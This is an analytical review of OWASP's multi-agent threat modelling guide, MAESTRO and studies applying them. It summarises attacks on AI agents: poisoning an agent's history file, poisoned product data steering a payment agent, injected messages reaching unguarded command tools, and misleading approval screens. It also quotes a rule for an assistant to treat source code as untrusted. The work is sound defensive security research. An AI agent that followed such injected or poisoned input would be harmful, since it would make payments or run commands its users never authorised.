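The paper therefore gives a team more possible threats to consider, but no estimate of how common or damaging they are. A team with limited time could start with permission inheritance, which it can check by listing what each agent is allowed to do.

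### What does a score of 65.3% mean?

In March 2026, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty scored 16 AI security frameworks against 193 threats in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They wrote it for Crew Scaler, a small organisation, in response to a request for information from the US standards agency NIST. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%.

The team gave a generative AI model an 86-chapter technical description of agentic systems and asked it to identify threats and explain how each differed from the known risks of a single, stateless model. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them for accuracy and relevance, and the team removed or revised those that failed. The final list has 193 main threats in nine categories, including data leakage, memory poisoning and trust exploitation.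 The team scored every framework against every threat on a three-point scale.

Some threats concern details that a layer-by-layer analysis could easily miss. For instance, an approval screen may show a person what one agent intends to do while hiding that a second will make a payment and a third will change a financial database. The person then approves the whole sequence with one click after seeing only part of it. Requiring a separate approval for each agent also causes trouble, because a reviewer who gets five requests for one job may stop reading them.

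The list also has overlaps. Two separately numbered threats concern tools that run unseen behind suggestions on a user's screen, so a framework that ignores this problem loses marks twice. Other threats, such as an attacker hijacking a keyboard shortcut to obtain an approval, can occur even with a single agent.

The 65.3% is probably an average score expressed as a percentage of the maximum, since 1.96 out of 3 comes to 65.3%, rather than the share of threats that OWASP covers. If OWASP had covered 65.3% of all 193 threats, it would have covered a majority in at least one category, but Nguyen and colleagues report that no framework does so. An average score would also fit the paper's other averages, which include 1.231 for non-determinism, the category that the 16 frameworks cover worst.

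If the scale runs from 1 to 3, a framework with the lowest mark on every threat would still receive 33%. An average of 1.96 would be about 48% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, and it is slightly below the 2 that the team set as its expected minimum. OWASP would still rank first, but its lead would be weak evidence that its coverage is adequate.

Nguyen and colleagues give the 65.3% score to the Agentic Security Initiative as a whole, not to the guide itself. The initiative has published both the threat list and the guide, among other documents. They also rank the initiative first for the design phase, when teams usually begin threat modelling. For development and operation, the highest scores went to a toolkit for responsible generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

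## How have practitioners used the guide?

Most published examples use MAESTRO, not the guide. Huang released MAESTRO eleven weeks before OWASP released the guide, and analysts can use its seven layers without the guide or OWASP's threat list. Even an analyst who combines the layers with the list may not have used the guide. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider labels threats with OWASP's numbers and uses MAESTRO's layers to check that he has covered every component, but he organises the analysis around five zones where attacks enter and spread.

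There is less evidence that people used the guide itself. Wallarm drew on it for its MCP checklist, and Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt proposed extensions to it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists it in its references under the wrong year. None of these describes a team applying the guide to its own system. Some companies may have done so privately, since a threat model lists weaknesses they have good reason to keep secret.

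### The community playbook

The most extensive public use of the guide is a playbook that builds on it, released by the Agentic Threat Modeling project on 13 February 2026. According to the playbook's *Changelog* (2026), the first release had 13 main chapters, four shorter guides, two new worked examples and instructions for an AI assistant. This does not show how many teams have used the playbook.

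The playbook expands Huang's six steps into ten phases. The table applies each phase to the expense-claims agent.

| Phase | Example for the expense-claims agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Business context | How much money the agent can pay out, and which regulations apply |
| 2. Architecture | The policy database belongs to layer 2 and the approval tool to layer 3 |
| 3. Threat actors | A dishonest employee, or the agent itself after an attacker takes it over |
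| 4. Trust boundaries | The point where a receipt from outside the company reaches the model |
| 5. Asset flows | Where the system stores, sends and deletes employees' bank details |
| 6. Threat identification | An invented policy rule leads to an improper payment |
| 7. Mitigation planning | The approval tool should reject large claims that have no receipt |
| 8. Code validation | Whether the source code actually contains that check |
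| 9. Residual risk | Who accepts the risk that a forged receipt will still get through |
| 10. Output | A report and a schedule of repairs |

Phase 8 is an especially useful addition because a threat model can list a defence that nobody built. But it requires access to the source code, which a company may not have for a supplier's agent.

The playbook's *Quickstart* has a 30-minute version for teams with little time. The team spends five minutes each on business context, layers and trust boundaries, ten on threats and five on defences. It should end up with 10 to 15 threats, which leaves a minute or less to identify each one and record who might exploit it, how, and with what effect. The playbook describes the result as "not a complete threat model".

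The short version also recommends that teams concentrate on layers 1, 3, 4 and 6, where the worst threats are expected. That could lead teams to neglect layer 2, which includes the database through which an invented rule led to a $950 payment in the playbook's example.

The playbook's *Risk Scoring Methodology* helps a team decide what to fix first. The team rates a threat's severity and likelihood on four-point scales, and a table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 1 (low) to 4 (critical). The team then adjusts the level for existing defences:

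Effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The implementation status is 0 for no defence, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. A critical risk with a partial defence scores 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, the same as a medium risk with no defence. This helps with sorting a long list, but there is no evidence that a critical risk is exactly twice as bad as a medium one. A complete defence also reduces the score to zero, however much damage its failure would cause. The team therefore assesses the remaining risk separately in phase 9 of the playbook.

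The chapter on the ten phases ranks threats with a different formula, which multiplies severity, likelihood and the gap in the defences, then divides by the cost of the repair. A critical threat with an expensive repair can therefore rank below a medium threat with a cheap one. A team should choose one formula before it starts, or two analysts may produce different priorities from identical ratings.

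The AI assistant runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to the playbook's home page, the user opens the playbook there and types "threat model my system". The assistant asks five questions to decide how detailed the analysis should be. The user then describes the system in phases 1 to 5 and says in phase 8 how much of the source code is available. The assistant works out the threats, defences and remaining risks, and the user reviews each result.

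This saves a lot of writing, but it leaves the hardest part of the exercise to a language model. An experienced analyst might notice a missing threat, but a beginner, who needs the most help, probably would not.

The instructions require the assistant to check the threat numbers it has used and to treat source code as untrusted, since a comment in the code could contain instructions meant to mislead it. The project also warns that unofficial copies of the playbook may contain weakened defences, and that everything the user enters goes to Anthropic for processing. A company that cannot share its system design can fill in the templates by hand.

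One of the new worked examples partly makes up for the guide's shortage of true multi-agent systems. In it, three agents work together to move software changes from review to release. However, the example numbers its own threats from T1, so its labels don't match OWASP's. Its T1, for instance, corresponds to OWASP's T2 and T6.

### A network-monitoring agent

The remaining examples are uses of MAESTRO. Pallavi Zambare, Venkata Nikhil Thanikella and Ying Liu of Texas Tech University built an agent that watches network traffic, looks for attacks and reports them on a dashboard. Their paper, *Securing Agentic AI: Threat Modeling and Risk Analysis for Network Monitoring Agentic AI System*, does not cite the guide. It is separate from the similarly titled paper with nine threats.

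The team used MAESTRO to map ten threats and rated each from 1 to 3 for likelihood, impact and ease of exploitation. It multiplied the three ratings to give each threat a score of up to 27. Resource exhaustion scored 27, while poisoning of the agent's stored knowledge scored 9, tied for the lowest. The team then tested both threats.

To test resource exhaustion, they replayed a recorded denial-of-service attack at 10,000 packets per second. The agent slowed down but kept working, and the time between dashboard updates grew from the normal 7–8 seconds to more than 13 seconds. One passage describes this as an increase of about 13 times, apparently by mistake.

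For the poisoning test, Zambare and colleagues added 20 false reports of serious attacks to the agent's history file. The agent uses this file to set how long it records traffic, so it responded as if the network were under heavy attack and made much longer recordings. These slowed detection and used up memory and processing power. They give 34 seconds as a typical recording time before the attack but no figure for afterwards.

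The second test is more useful for MAESTRO because it demonstrates a cross-layer threat in working software, where false data in layer 2 overloaded the infrastructure in layer 4. It also casts doubt on the scores, because the team rated poisoning as hard to exploit, then concluded from the test that it took little effort. The highest rating for ease of exploitation would have raised poisoning's score from 9 to 27. The low rating makes sense only if an attacker would struggle to reach the history file, which the researchers edited by hand.

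Their layer assignments are no more consistent, since two tables in the paper give different main layers for four of the ten threats. Supply-chain compromise, for instance, is in layer 6 in one table and layer 2 in the other. The prototype also ran on a single machine, so the tests provide little evidence about threats between agents across a network. The team did not model the system with another method, which might have found the same two weaknesses.

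### Payments by AI agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. A signed digital document called a mandate authorises each purchase. The signature prevents anyone from changing the mandate later, but it does not protect the information used to create it. For example, a dishonest merchant could feed the agent false product data, and the user would then sign a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

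In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) used MAESTRO to identify 48 threats to version 0.2 of the protocol. They wrote down a rule for assigning threats to layers, which the network-monitoring study lacked. A threat belongs in layer 1 only if it depends on how the model behaves, as when poisoned text sways the agent before the user signs. If an attacker alters a tool or its description, the threat belongs in layer 2, 3 or 7, depending on what the attacker changed. The rule is fairly clear about layer 1, but analysts could still disagree about which of the other three applies.

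The team scored each threat with AIVSS, another OWASP project. An appendix to the AIVSS documentation maps MAESTRO's layers to AIVSS's own list of risks. AIVSS averages a conventional severity score out of 10 with a second score for ten agentic properties, such as autonomy and tool use. The team then multiplied the average by 0.97 because nobody had yet seen these attacks in real deployments. Poisoning the agent before the user signs scored 8.3 for conventional severity and 6.5 for agentic properties, which gives 7.2 overall, just above the high-risk threshold of 7.0.

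A threat can score differently in each of five ways of deploying the protocol. Reusing an old mandate scores 6.3 with one shopping agent and 6.7 with several, because several agents can reuse it at once. This is a rare attempt to quantify how much extra agents add to a threat, although the size of the increase comes from the scoring formula, not an experiment. The formula can also make serious attacks look milder. Mandate reuse has a conventional score of 8.9, which would be high risk, but the formula's averaging moves it into the medium band because the attack depends less on agentic properties.

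Eight threats reached the high band in at least one deployment. No complete public deployment existed, so Aviv and colleagues built a test system and demonstrated five attacks on it that together covered all eight threats. These attacks are stronger evidence than a list of plausible scenarios, though a company's real payment system might have defences the test system lacked.

### Scanning code with TITO

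TITO (Threat In and Threat Out) is an open-source program that looks for threats in source code. Leath and Huang (2026) describe how they added MAESTRO's layers to it in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. Huang invented MAESTRO, so their paper is not an independent assessment.

Despite its title, the paper gives detailed results for only one system, an unnamed assistant that it calls "representative". The assistant can run commands, edit files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, such as databases and secrets, with 169 data flows between them, and identified nine threats.

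The most serious finding was that the program sent its OpenAI key to an outside address, which Leath and Huang do not specify. Programs normally send such a key to OpenAI to identify themselves, so this was a leak only if the key went elsewhere or was sent insecurely.

A more informative finding was a path from the user's message through the model to the tools, with no permission check. An attacker who manipulated the model could therefore run commands on the machine. The agent also saved its conversations, so malicious instructions could affect later sessions. A conventional scanner might flag the command tool but miss that a stranger's message could control it.

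Leath and Huang say they have scanned dozens of other agents and that every one with access to tools had critical findings. They publish no data on these scans and no false-alarm rate. One moderately complex agent produced 204 recommendations, far more than most teams could act on at once.

TITO can run whenever a developer proposes a change, report only the new threats and block the change if a threat is critical. This addresses a weakness of written threat models, which become outdated as soon as somebody adds a tool. But TITO covers only layers 1 to 3. Although it can detect messages between agents in the code it scans, it cannot yet analyse the agent ecosystem in layer 7, where a company's agents interact with other people's.

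Other accounts of MAESTRO also come from those with a stake in it. Huang and Habler (2025) applied it to Agent2Agent in *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework*, a week after the guide appeared. IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, has published instructions for using MAESTRO.

No published study appears to compare teams that used the guide with teams that did not. Aviv and colleagues compared their threat list with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. They also used eight raters to check whether other experts would reach the same severity ratings. Both tests covered only one team's threats and scores, and a team using the guide might do better or worse.

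### What has OWASP published since?

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025, ranks broad categories of risk (ASI01 to ASI10) and recommends defences. For example, Nguyen and colleagues credit ASI04 with controls that detect altered tools by comparing them with a recorded digital fingerprint. A team that has found threats with the guide can use the Top 10 to decide which to address first.

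The playbook matches threats T1 to T15 with OWASP's ten ASI categories, but its category names are unreliable. It lists ASI02 as identity and access failures, while in OWASP's list ASI02 is tool misuse and ASI03 covers identity. OWASP's list is the better source for the names.

OWASP followed with the second edition of its agentic security report in June 2026 and *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) in November. The latter overlaps most with the guide, since it covers both single agents and multi-agent systems. Its main purpose is to help developers and defenders design, build and run secure applications, so it is a good place to look for defences after threat modelling.

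None of these publications appears to revise or replace the guide. In mid-November 2026, OWASP still offered version 1.0 from April 2025 on the guide's page, with no notice of a newer edition. A team that follows the guide today should use its procedure with the December 2025 edition of the threat list.
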